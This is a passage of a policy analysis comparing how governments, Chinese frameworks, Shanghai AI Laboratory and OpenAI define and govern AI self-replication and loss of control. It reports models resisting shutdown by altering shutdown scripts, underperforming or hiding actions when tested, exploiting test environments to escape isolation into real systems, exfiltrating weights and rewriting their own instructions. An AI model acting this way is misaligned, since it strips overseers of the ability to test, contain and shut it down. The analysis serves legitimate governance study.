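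The leaders do not mention replication. Their central demand is that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". A system that copied itself onto servers its operator could not reach would violate this principle. An unapproved copy that engineers could switch off at once might not, since people would still have control. The leaders make no exception for approved copying, but they hardly need one because their principle prohibits loss of control, not copying itself.

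The leaders write that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. In response, they want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators. They also ask UN member states to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This proposal revives the idea of thresholds from Seoul and would give an international body some responsibility for them. But the leaders do not name the capabilities, and the only consequence they state for crossing a threshold is that states would be convened.

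In *We must pressure AI companies*, a Future of Life Institute statement, Brakel (2026) called the proposals "excellent first steps" and asked for binding oversight. Brakel also urged governments to invest in ways to verify AI hardware, which could support a later agreement that includes China and the United States.

### The Paris declaration of November 2026

Seven weeks later, a smaller group of governments signed a more detailed text with companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, among them France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. An earlier list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries and also names non-profits such as Bengio's LawZero. No Chinese government body or company appears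 on either list.

The signatories cite the companies' Seoul commitments and the leaders' September call, but not the Seoul ministerial statement, the one that named replication. They refer instead to "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also want to share information about "AI control incidents". An unapproved copy running on an outside server would presumably count as one, but the signatories have not yet agreed how to classify such incidents.

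Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA considers the declaration weak. For replication, the weakness is in the companies' commitment to have mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. If a model copied itself onto someone else's server, the commitment would not cover that copy because it would be outside the developer's control.

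## How do China's official frameworks describe replication?

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, named self-replication in the first two versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework as part of a possible future in which AI competes with people for control. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds a passage on models that evade their operators, but that passage does not mention copying.

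### Who writes the framework, and what force it has

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places TC260 under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which it describes as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260 published version 2.0 with the national computer emergency response centre, another body under the CAC. The acknowledgements include universities, research laboratories, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, Xinhua names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre among the drafters. The wording is therefore a fair guide to what the regulator and its expert advisers could agree on.

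The framework is guidance, not law. Officials call version 2.0 a "technical document" in the CAC's announcement, which Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* prints in English. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told state television that 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen compares it to a ruler (尺子) that regulators can hold up against a company in the Chinese interview, published in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

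Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn the framework into binding standards much faster than the United States does with similar documents. Four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites research on a wider shift in Chinese AI policy from "soft law first" towards a combination of soft and hard law. If the passages on loss of control also become binding standards, companies and testers will need a definition of replication that they can apply.

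### The passages of 2024 and 2025

Version 1.0 covers replication under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", which TC260 placed last among the "ethical risks" of using AI, after discrimination and damage to the traditional social order. In its own English text, TC260 wrote of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", becoming self-aware, seeking external power and finally "attempting to seize control from humans". The passage is one sentence long and defines none of these terms.

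Jiang (2025) gives the version 2.0 passage in China Daily's English in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. TC260 thought it "cannot be excluded" that AI would one day make sudden, unexpectedly large "leaps" in intelligence. AI might then start "autonomously acquiring external resources, self-replicating", become self-aware and seek power beyond what people had given it, which would create a risk of it "vying with humanity for control". The same four items appear in the same order in both years, and TC260 treated them as future possibilities both times.

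The official English translation of 1.0 is a little more alarming than other translations. TC260's translators wrote that "there is a risk" of these things. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), paraphrases the same passage as a possibility that "could not be ruled out", and describes AI as "competing with humans for control" rather than trying to seize it. Reuters' wording is close to China Daily's English for 2.0 and probably follows the Chinese more closely. If so, 2.0 sounds softer in English because of the translation, not because TC260 became less worried.

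The cause of the danger changes from the fast development of AI in 1.0 to an abrupt, unexpected leap in intelligence in 2.0. This makes the scenario more urgent, because people would have little warning. But it also separates replication from the systems that companies sell today, and a regulator who expects copying only after a leap has no particular reason to look for it in an ordinary model. TC260 doesn't specify what causes the leap. It could be a system improving itself, which the scientists' Beijing statement would forbid, or engineers training a much better model.

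Two of the four items, acquiring resources and making copies, are also in ARC Evals' definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, but TC260 did not include adaptation. Seeking power is a separate red line in the Beijing statement. In this passage, neither version of the framework exempts copies that an engineer has approved, and "autonomously" describes how the AI gets its resources.

In version 2.0, TC260 also moved the passage into a new third class of "derivative" risks, which covers the effects of AI on society at large. Other risks in the class include falling demand for labour, pressure on electricity and water supplies, and emotional dependence on chatbots. Officials responsible for those subjects deal with slow social change and would not normally check whether a model can copy its weights to another server.

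### Replication as part of an awakening

TC260 listed self-replication next to self-awareness and the pursuit of power, which suggested that an AI would develop interests of its own and copy itself to serve them. But software can copy itself without self-awareness. Computer worms have spread between machines since the 1980s, and an AI agent can install its own weights on a server because an engineer asked it to or because a second copy would finish the job sooner.

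This makes the passage hard to apply. An investigator can find a running copy and work out how it got there, but no agreed test shows whether a system is self-aware. The grammar allows two readings. If replication counts only as part of the whole sequence, nobody could establish that an actual event fits the description. If each item is a separate warning sign, a copy the system made without help would be enough to cause concern, whether or not the system was self-aware. The second reading is more useful to a regulator, although most readers will probably notice the self-awareness first. Jiang, for example, introduces the passage as a warning about self-awareness and mentions replication only when quoting it.

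The story also distracts from more ordinary routes to the same result. A thief could tell a stolen model to spread, or a company could give an agent far more access than it needs. Either could leave copies running where the developer cannot stop them, without the AI having any ambitions.

Some advisers to Chinese officials now distinguish AI systems' behaviour from awareness. One is Hu Naying, a deputy director of safety governance at the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Hu's *AI越界警示* (2026) discusses recent cases in which models left their test environments and entered real systems. In Hu's view, these cases do not show that AI is generally out of control, still less that it is self-aware, and apparent deception can do real harm without proving a humanlike intention.

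Hu uses the term 行为越界 ("behaviour that crosses the boundary") to describe a model going beyond its task or authorisation, getting round safety constraints and doing things nobody permitted. A model that copied itself without approval would easily fit this description, whatever its intent, but Hu does not list copying as an example.

The usual Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, is less precise. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese literature has no definition of it for AI and derives two meanings from general usage. A system can be 失控 because it no longer follows set rules or people's wishes, or because people have lost the ability to steer and manage it. An official who reports a 失控 incident could mean either. If a model copies itself against instructions and an engineer deletes the copy a minute later, the model was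 失控 only in the first sense.

### What changed in version 3.0

In section 2.1.1(d) of 3.0, headed "behaviour that deviates from expectations" (行为偏离预期), TC260 describes models that break rules to complete a task or reach a goal. They may obtain system permissions and external resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive testers, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

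A box beside the passage gives examples from industry reports. Some models refused users' instructions to shut down and kept working after altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. In another case, models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in their environment, escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems. TC260 does not name the models. The last example resembles the July 2026 intrusion at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which The Straits Times attributes to escaped OpenAI agents.

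The phrase "external resources" carries over from the old list, and TC260 has added "without authorisation" (不经授权). Self-replication, self-awareness and the pursuit of power do not appear in the new passage. It sits among the inherent flaws of models, alongside false outputs and weak safety training, rather than among ethical or social effects. The three passages compare as follows:

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026), section 2.1.1(d) and box |
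|---|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | Ethical, from using AI | Derivative | Inherent to models |
| Cause | Fast technical progress | A sudden leap in intelligence | Pursuit of a task or goal |
| Time | Future | Future | Possible now, with reported cases |
| Acquiring resources | Yes | Yes | Yes, without authorisation |
| Self-replication | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-awareness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seeking power | Yes | Yes | No |
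| Deceiving testers | No | No | Yes |
| Refusing shutdown | No | No | Yes |

This is a better description of what models do. The behaviours are observable, and engineers can study their cause, since a model that pursues a goal too single-mindedly may treat a shutdown command as an obstacle. Leaving out copying is understandable if the drafters covered only behaviour in recent incident reports. But researchers in China had been publishing replication tests for well over a year by then, and TC260 could have cited them.

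The word 自我复制 (self-replication) is also absent from the preface, the governing principles and the rest of the section on inherent risks. Version 3.0 still mentions escape from human control (脱离人类控制), which TC260 gives as an extreme example of a derivative risk in the introduction to its risk categories. Any successor to the old sentence would therefore belong in section 2.3, on derivative risks, with its countermeasures in section 3.3. If self-replication still appears there, 3.0 has a remote scenario that includes copying and a current one that doesn't. If not, 3.0 no longer mentions replication separately and covers it only through the general language about control.

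Other parts of 3.0 cover related risks. In the preface, TC260 says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and asks whether people will be able to foresee and control its speed and direction. Self-improvement is the "improve" half of the Beijing scientists' red line, but TC260 treats it only as something to watch. TC260 also warns that users can remove the safety mechanisms from open-weight models and that developers cannot update or repair every copy. People make those copies, but they would be just as hard to reach if a model had made them.

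In its section on cyberattacks, TC260 also describes agents that start attacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. It separately warns that attackers could build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. People do the spreading in that case, so this does not describe self-replication either.

Whether the new passage covers replication depends on how the copy is made. A model that breaks into a server and installs itself there has taken permissions and resources without authorisation, so the passage covers it even though it does not mention copying. The case is less clear for an agent that starts a second instance, unprompted, on a server its engineers have already given it. The agent has taken nothing new, so only the broad heading about unexpected behaviour would apply. If the engineers asked for the second instance, the passage does not apply, because the agent has done what they expected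 with resources they provided.

### Countermeasures and risk grades

The measures attached to the 2024 passage have little to do with what it describes. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists two countermeasures for ethical risks. One is to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination. The other is to equip AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and fields that affect public safety with efficient emergency controls. These controls would help against a system that was getting out of control, but the framework calls for them only in those areas, so a research model that copied itself out of a laboratory might not have them.

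In Version 1.0, TC260 also proposed that the authorities register AI systems that had reached a certain level of "computing and reasoning capacities" or were used in specific industries, and require protection throughout their life cycle. It didn't specify the level. The Beijing scientists had paired a similar registration proposal with a red line on replication, but TC260 did not include one.

Version 2.0 includes measures against loss of control. Its appendix on trustworthy AI calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations". According to Geopolitechs, developers should also be able to roll a model back to an earlier version. All of these measures work only on systems that the operator can still reach, so to prevent replication, the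 operator would have to use them before a copy exists.

TC260 also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, which SESEC lists. The grade depends on the application, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. The ability to replicate is not a separate factor, though it might count towards the level of intelligence. Scale of use is a poor guide to how far a model that can copy itself could spread, since even one with a few dozen users in a laboratory could spread well beyond them. Drafters could address this in the formal grading standard, which TC260 invited organisations to help write ten days after publishing 2.0.

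In version 3.0, TC260 keeps the same three factors and adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. The new version puts more weight on matching measures to grades, according to China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators spot-check them. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, says China still lacks routine professional tests for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails.

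Neither official mentions a replication test. Hu, too, thinks the methods for testing high-risk autonomous abilities are unfinished, and wants testers to examine both what a model can do and whether it stays within its limits. That would separate capability from propensity, as a replication test also should. The work is at an early stage, which may partly explain why TC260 has not set a level at which a model's ability to copy itself becomes unacceptable.

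The closest thing to an approval rule is in separate guidelines for AI agents, which the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026. Under these guidelines, users should keep final decision-making authority over an agent's autonomous decisions, according to The Straits Times. Developers must also get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Final authority falls short of prior approval, because a user who can cancel an agent's decision to copy itself has that authority even if the agent never asked. The rule also gives this authority to the user, who for an open-weight model could be anyone who downloads it.

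Hu proposes a stricter rule for operations that involve money, important data or production equipment, which people should confirm first. Renting a server would need confirmation because it costs money, but starting a copy on a machine the company already owns might not.

### "Always remain under human control"

Xi Jinping put this approach into political language at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and told the authorities to watch both its intrinsic and derivative risks, The Straits Times reports. These are two of TC260's risk categories. Two months later, TC260 ended the last of its five principles in 3.0 with nearly the same words, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

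TC260 had adopted the idea before Xi's speech, adding a principle on "preventing loss of control" in version 2.0 of its framework. Jiang reports that the cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing explained at the time that this meant keeping AI firmly under human control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory thought this had become the framework's central aim and called the change a "major leap". Xi's speech gave the idea more authority. Standards drafters can safely build on a phrase that the country's leader has used in public, and officials in other ministries are likely to repeat it.

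The Chinese formula requires an outcome but doesn't specify what would violate it. The September 2026 call by national and European leaders makes almost the same demand, so at this level of generality Beijing and the mostly Western governments behind the call already agree.

Other senior officials have focused on different dangers. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. His concern was who controls AI, rather than whether people can control it at all. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. Such a law would be a natural place for Xi's formula, but its drafters would have to decide what counts as losing control.

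### A broad rule or an avoided commitment

A supporter of TC260's wording can argue that it covers replication without naming it. People lose control of a system when its copies run where they can't stop them, and the principle forbids that outcome however the copies were made. It also covers a system that hides on a single server and never copies itself, which a rule against replication would miss. Broad wording also lasts longer, whereas a definition based on the agents of 2024 might already be out of date, given that the drafters have rewritten their list of risks every year. Since regulators may use the framework as a standard, they could challenge a company over a model that spreads without first proving that the model met a technical definition.

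However, TC260 does not prohibit AI systems from copying themselves in any of these passages, or developers from building systems that can. It describes replication as a risk, and even in 2024 and 2025 it placed that risk in the future. It does prohibit things elsewhere. The state television interviewer who spoke to Wen said 3.0 lists prohibited acts in downloading and using open-source models and so draws "red lines" (红线), according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Those prohibitions apply to what people do with models. China also did not sign the Seoul ministers' wording on replication, though perhaps for unrelated reasons.

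An economic motive for avoiding a red line on replication is plausible. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and Sheehan and Singer describe the government as generally supportive of them. A ban on systems able to copy themselves would be hard to reconcile with that policy, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can give it access to its own weights. In 3.0, TC260 still calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). This doesn't prove that the drafters avoided a red line on purpose. They may simply have wanted to protect control and seen copying as one of several ways to lose it.

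The broad reading is most useful after something has gone wrong, when a regulator can conclude that people have lost control of a copy nobody can stop. It is much less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model that has just installed itself on a new server in a test. No one has lost control at that point, and if the engineers set up the test, the model also had their authorisation. Under the Beijing scientists' clause, the developer would at least have reason to ask whether the model had crossed a red line.

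## How do Chinese laboratories and industry commitments define replication?

The most exact Chinese definition of replication comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. It appears in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the laboratory published in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. Chinese companies have signed several safety pledges, but none of these pledges is known to mention replication. No Chinese developer is known to have published a threshold for it.

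### Shanghai AI Laboratory's definition

Shanghai AI Lab applied the framework to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Under the paper's definition, an agent self-replicates when it "autonomously deploys a complete, functional replica of itself" on other machines or clusters "without human supervision". The replica must include the model weights, the application code and the runtime environment (the installed software the program needs to run).

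An engineer can check most of this by inspecting a server. A file of weights that has not been run is not a functional replica. Neither is a second instance on the same machine, though that instance could cross the Beijing scientists' red line.

"Supervision" is harder to define, because it could mean that someone approved the copy, watched it happen or was able to step in. Suppose a company gives an agent advance approval to start extra copies of itself when traffic rises at night, and nobody watches it do so. On a plain reading, the agent has replicated itself without supervision, although ordinary cloud software has added servers automatically for years.

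The laboratory partly deals with this by describing more serious forms of replication. An agent might ignore resource quotas or instructions not to spread, or use so much computing power that other services fail. Worse, it might hide its copies, evade detection or spread across clusters "without explicit authorization". Authorisation therefore affects how serious a case is, whereas in the Beijing clause approval helps decide whether there is a violation. Investigators can apply the laboratory's approach more easily, because finding a copy is usually simpler than establishing who allowed it.

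*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), kept the definition word for word. It added a test in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the agent's service, but did not add resistance to shutdown to the definition. The framework's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists 1.5 as the current version and describes the tests as covering "capability and propensity for self-replication". To test for propensity, the laboratory gives an agent a job that doesn't mention copying.

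### Red and yellow lines

The laboratory sorts models into three zones for each risk. A developer may release a green-zone model routinely, with continued monitoring. A model past the yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is past the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

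A developer can resume work once its safeguards are good enough, so this red line works like the thresholds in the companies' Seoul commitments, not like an unconditional ban. The yellow line is similar to the early-warning thresholds that the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice.

In this scheme a red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could contribute to it. Such a threat arises from a combination of three conditions:

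- The deployment environment, meaning the machines and permissions an agent has and the controls that limit it.
- The threat source, meaning whatever drives the system away from what people intended, such as a badly specified goal or weak oversight.
- The enabling capability, meaning the skills the agent needs, such as coding and using tools.

A model with the skill to replicate lacks the environment if it cannot reach its own weights or a second machine. An agent with both the skill and the access lacks the threat source if it shows no sign of acting against its operator's intentions. That agent could still cross the Beijing red line, which depends on what a system is able to do without approval.

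The environment condition offers little reassurance about open-weight models, because whoever downloads one chooses its environment. Thirteen of the 18 models in the 2025 assessment were open, so their developers would have to assume that someone will give the models every permission they need.

The threat source also determines how the laboratory classifies an event. AI45Lab defines misuse as harm from malicious outsiders, and loss of control as the result of a model's own tendency to undermine control. If a thief orders a stolen model to spread, that is misuse, even if the copies are identical to ones an agent made unprompted. The distinction helps in choosing safeguards, but anyone counting cases of replication would have to look in both categories.

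No model in the 2025 assessment crossed a red line. For self-replication, most models were in the green zone, and several reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were in the yellow zone. For uncontrolled AI research, a related risk, the laboratory set its yellow line at a safety score of 0.8 but concluded that current methods could not reliably define the red line. For deception, it wanted to use expert judgement as well as scores to determine the red line. The same caution about the red line probably applies to self-replication, which is also a loss-of-control risk.

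All this is far more specific than TC260, which mentions self-replication as a future risk without defining it. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests existing models and attaches a consequence to each zone. It uses "intent" to mean an agent's internal decision to copy itself in response to the state of the system, such as an overloaded service. The word sounds a little like TC260's self-aware AI, but testers can look for such a decision in the agent's commands without judging whether the agent is conscious.

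### Copying and improvement as separate risks

The Beijing scientists put copying and improvement in one red line, while the laboratory separates them. In the 2025 assessment, its category for improvement, "uncontrolled AI R&D", refers to a model that appears to share its developers' goals during development while secretly pursuing others. A model that openly designed a stronger successor without approval would cross the Beijing line but would not fit this definition.

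In 2026, Liu and colleagues studied agents that change as they accumulate memories and tools, which is closer to self-improvement. In one 48-hour experiment, agents built with the open-source program OpenClaw took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some rewrote the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and attacked each with 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. All four models resisted more attacks than before. The number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 on the weakest model, but by only one on the strongest.

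The Beijing clause forbids an agent from improving itself without approval. An agent that rewrites its own instructions unprompted and becomes harder to fool has arguably done that. Liu and colleagues, however, were asking whether the changes made agents less safe, so they treat the result as mildly reassuring.

### Yi Zeng's alternative

Yi Zeng, who signed the Beijing statement, has also criticised it. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues accept that the statement was only a first step but call its five red lines "somewhat ad hoc" because the signatories had no theory to explain and justify them.

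Zeng and colleagues divide an AI-caused existential catastrophe into three phases: something triggers a failure, the system begins to harm people, and the harm grows until it threatens human existence. In their theory, a red line should remove dangerous triggers, speed up the response to a failure, or put obstacles between the failure and the catastrophe. It should also hold when the system's own values have failed. They contrast this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which describe how a properly functioning robot behaves.

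They propose four red lines. AI must not:

- bypass effective human oversight;
- help anyone take action against masses of people without their consent;
- change the operating rules of essential infrastructure without human authorisation;
- independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity.

None of these red lines mentions replication, and the paper is inconsistent about which one covers it. Zeng and colleagues say the infrastructure line addresses self-replication by limiting how far AI can expand the systems it runs on. But when they match the Beijing red lines to their own, they put "autonomous replication or improvement" under the research line, as a product of research that does not benefit people.

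Replication fits better under the infrastructure line, because an agent needs servers and electricity to copy itself but doesn't need to do any research. Placing it there also leads to a different kind of rule, in which people set the conditions for growth in advance and a system may expand within them. For example, a company might allow ten copies, and only the eleventh would break the rule. The Beijing scientists left open whether one general permission can cover later copies, but under this approach it can. However, a limit on infrastructure may miss small models, because a model that fits on a laptop could spread widely without altering infrastructure such as a power grid or payment system.

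Zeng and colleagues, one of whom was a signatory, also restate the Beijing clause's limit on capability as a limit on conduct. Their summary prohibits systems from "self-replicating or enhancing their capabilities" without approval and assistance, while the original prohibits systems that are able to do so.

### What the Chinese definitions share with ARA

Shanghai AI Laboratory borrowed much of its method from the West. It cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR on frontier risks. One of its evaluation tools was Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's open testing software. Liu and colleagues justify their update partly by citing METR's estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every seven months. Like Western company policies, the framework links levels of risk to safeguards.

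The definition itself is much narrower than ARC Evals' autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA):

| Element | ARA, 2023 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 and 2026 | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a copy | Weights and scaffold on new systems | Weights, code and runtime environment on other machines | Not defined |
| Acquiring resources | Required: money and computing power | Not required; overuse is a possible harm | Limits on expanding infrastructure |
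| Adapting or improving | Required | Not required | Improvement falls under the research line |
| Resisting shutdown | Not required | Not required; hiding copies makes a case worse | Covered only by the general line on oversight |
| Human approval | No condition | "Without human supervision" | Authorisation exempts changes to infrastructure rules |

A definition that does not require an agent to obtain money or adapt is easier to test and to meet. An agent can satisfy the laboratory's definition on a cluster that someone else pays for, even if it would stop running once the payments stopped.

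This narrower definition also has Western precedents. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a Fudan University paper, excludes scenarios in which an AI must first earn money and rent processors, and uses a task it considers about as complex as those in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's evaluations. The laboratory departs further from ARA by considering propensity, since ARC Evals measured only what a system could do.

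### The industry pledges

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) coordinated the pledge, China Daily reports. Carnegie saw a "surprising consensus" emerging between leading Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards.

A second round of commitments, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, came out in Chinese and English in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading Chinese institutions had launched the association around the time of the Paris summit (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment had suggested that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai would be an early test of whether concrete commitments would follow. It thought the government backed the association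 mainly to take part in global discussions, and that innovation remained the more immediate priority.

The second round restated the earlier commitments and added slightly more on frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. DeepSeek was absent from this round.

Neither pledge is known to mention replication. The term "frontier risks" could include it, as it does in the Shanghai framework, but a general promise to address such risks doesn't require a company to test whether its models copy themselves, or help anyone judge a model that has done so.

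The AIIA also led a pledge on AI agent safety that 13 Chinese companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Its work with cloud providers may matter more for replication. After OpenClaw became popular, the alliance began collecting good practices from these providers and running security tests. An agent that spreads by renting servers needs a provider to accept its account and payment, which gives the provider a chance to notice it. This wouldn't stop an agent that copies itself within a cluster it already controls.

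### What individual developers have published

No Chinese developer, including Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba, is known to have published its own definition of replication, or a threshold for it, by December 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists policies from Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, among others, but none from China. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) records no public safety framework for three of the companies it compares, and the five frameworks it lists are all American. AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it also describes compliance elsewhere as patchy. These surveys describe the situation in 2025 and could have missed a document published only in Chinese.

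Chinese developers did more on safety in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covers DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their rewards, Moonshot's curbs on using its Kimi models for cyberattacks, ByteDance's new safety department, and the staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Replication is not one of its headline topics. Staged release could still help if the company keeps the weights private during the first stage and uses that time to test the model for self-replication.

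Z.ai publicly supports red lines but isn't known to have told its customers or regulators what it would count as replication. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published replication results for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, so some public evidence exists for those models even without a company policy.

A replication threshold would also be awkward for companies that publish their models' weights. If a later test showed that a published model crossed the threshold, the company could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

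## How do Western developers' policies define replication?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had a threshold for autonomous replication in the first versions of their safety policies, published in 2023 and 2024. By December 2026 all three had apparently dropped it. OpenAI still defines replication, but only as a topic for research. The other two now focus on models that undermine human control or speed up AI research, and cover replication under those broader categories.

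### OpenAI's 2023 threshold

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), replication belonged to a category called "model autonomy", which had four levels from low to critical. A model reached the critical level if it could do any one of three things:

- "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction";
- "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", which means copying its own weights out of the company's systems;
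- do AI research entirely on its own, for example by finding and confirming a way to make training twice as efficient.

The first item is close to ARC Evals' notion of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), because "profitably" implies that the copies have to pay for themselves. A model that installs itself on one more server and then runs out of money does not qualify. The second item requires much less, since a model that can exfiltrate its weights meets it even if no copy ever runs. But it depends on the company's security as well as on the model, so OpenAI could bring a model below this part of the threshold by guarding the weights better, without reducing the model's capabilities.

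Whether a model had permission to replicate did not affect its rating. "Minimal human instruction" limits how much guidance the model gets, and OpenAI explained that the phrase meant instruction that did not list explicit approaches. If a user told a model to spread and the model worked out how, that would count.

OpenAI worried about autonomy for two reasons. People could use an autonomous model for large-scale misuse that is hard to shut down, and a model that could replicate or steal its own weights would be very difficult to control. OpenAI found acquiring resources much less alarming on its own. A model that rented a server from Amazon or completed a job on the freelance site Fiverr reached only the medium level, and OpenAI could still sell it.

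The company rated each model before and after applying safeguards. It could release a model only if the second rating was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. It therefore could not have released or further trained a model that could still replicate profitably with every safeguard in place. This rule came close to a red line, but good enough safeguards could lower the rating and allow development to resume.

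### OpenAI's 2025 definition

In April 2025, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split model autonomy into three categories. AI self-improvement became a "tracked category", meaning OpenAI tests for it before major releases and sets thresholds for safeguards. Long-range autonomy and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" became "research categories", which have no thresholds.

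Under OpenAI's current definition, a model capable of ARA can "survive, replicate, resist shutdown", obtain the resources to keep running and expand, and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The list is joined by "and", so a model must have all of these abilities, making the definition far narrower than ARC Evals', which required neither crime nor resistance to shutdown. OpenAI has also dropped self-exfiltration as a separate test, so the 2025 definition excludes a model that can exfiltrate its weights but not support itself afterwards, which would have been rated critical in 2023.

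OpenAI's definition counts the ability "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative", which is nearly the opposite of an approval clause. Read literally, the Seoul ministers' wording exempts a stolen model that a thief has told to spread, while OpenAI's definition includes it if the model has the other abilities too. The difference is sensible because OpenAI is describing what a model can do, and a thief's order doesn't reduce that.

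The definition ends by requiring that a model be able to do all this without using capabilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories. If a model spreads by finding unknown flaws in well-defended servers, the cybersecurity category applies instead. ARA therefore covers only models that spread by more ordinary methods, such as opening accounts under false names and paying for servers with the proceeds of fraud. OpenAI presumably wanted to avoid counting one risk twice, but its only definition of replication leaves out one of the more likely ways for a model to spread.

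OpenAI's framework lists one possible response to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), converting it into a tracked category. Until then, OpenAI promises to develop its account of how the harm could happen, work on tests, and publish summaries where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, periodically reviews the findings. None of this requires the company to delay a release or stop training.

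Some other research categories have more immediate effects. For instance, if a model deliberately does badly in tests, OpenAI has to work around this or assume that the model is more capable than it appears. Both versions of the framework include the word "replicate", but in 2023 a finding that a model could replicate might have stopped its development, while since 2025 the same finding would lead OpenAI to reorganise its categories.

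OpenAI says it demoted ARA because its accounts of how ARA would cause harm are "not yet sufficiently mature". A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not specify which of these five criteria ARA fails.

Two of OpenAI's tracked categories now cover parts of autonomous replication. In the cybersecurity category, OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could get past sandboxes and monitoring, and so defeat the company's efforts to manage every other risk. A model that reaches the high level in this category needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI suggests, as one such safeguard, designing the system so that a model lacks the means to persist long enough to do harm, which would also obstruct copying. The self-improvement category covers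 the other half of the Beijing scientists' red line. If a model reaches the critical level in that category, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### What a tracked category does in practice

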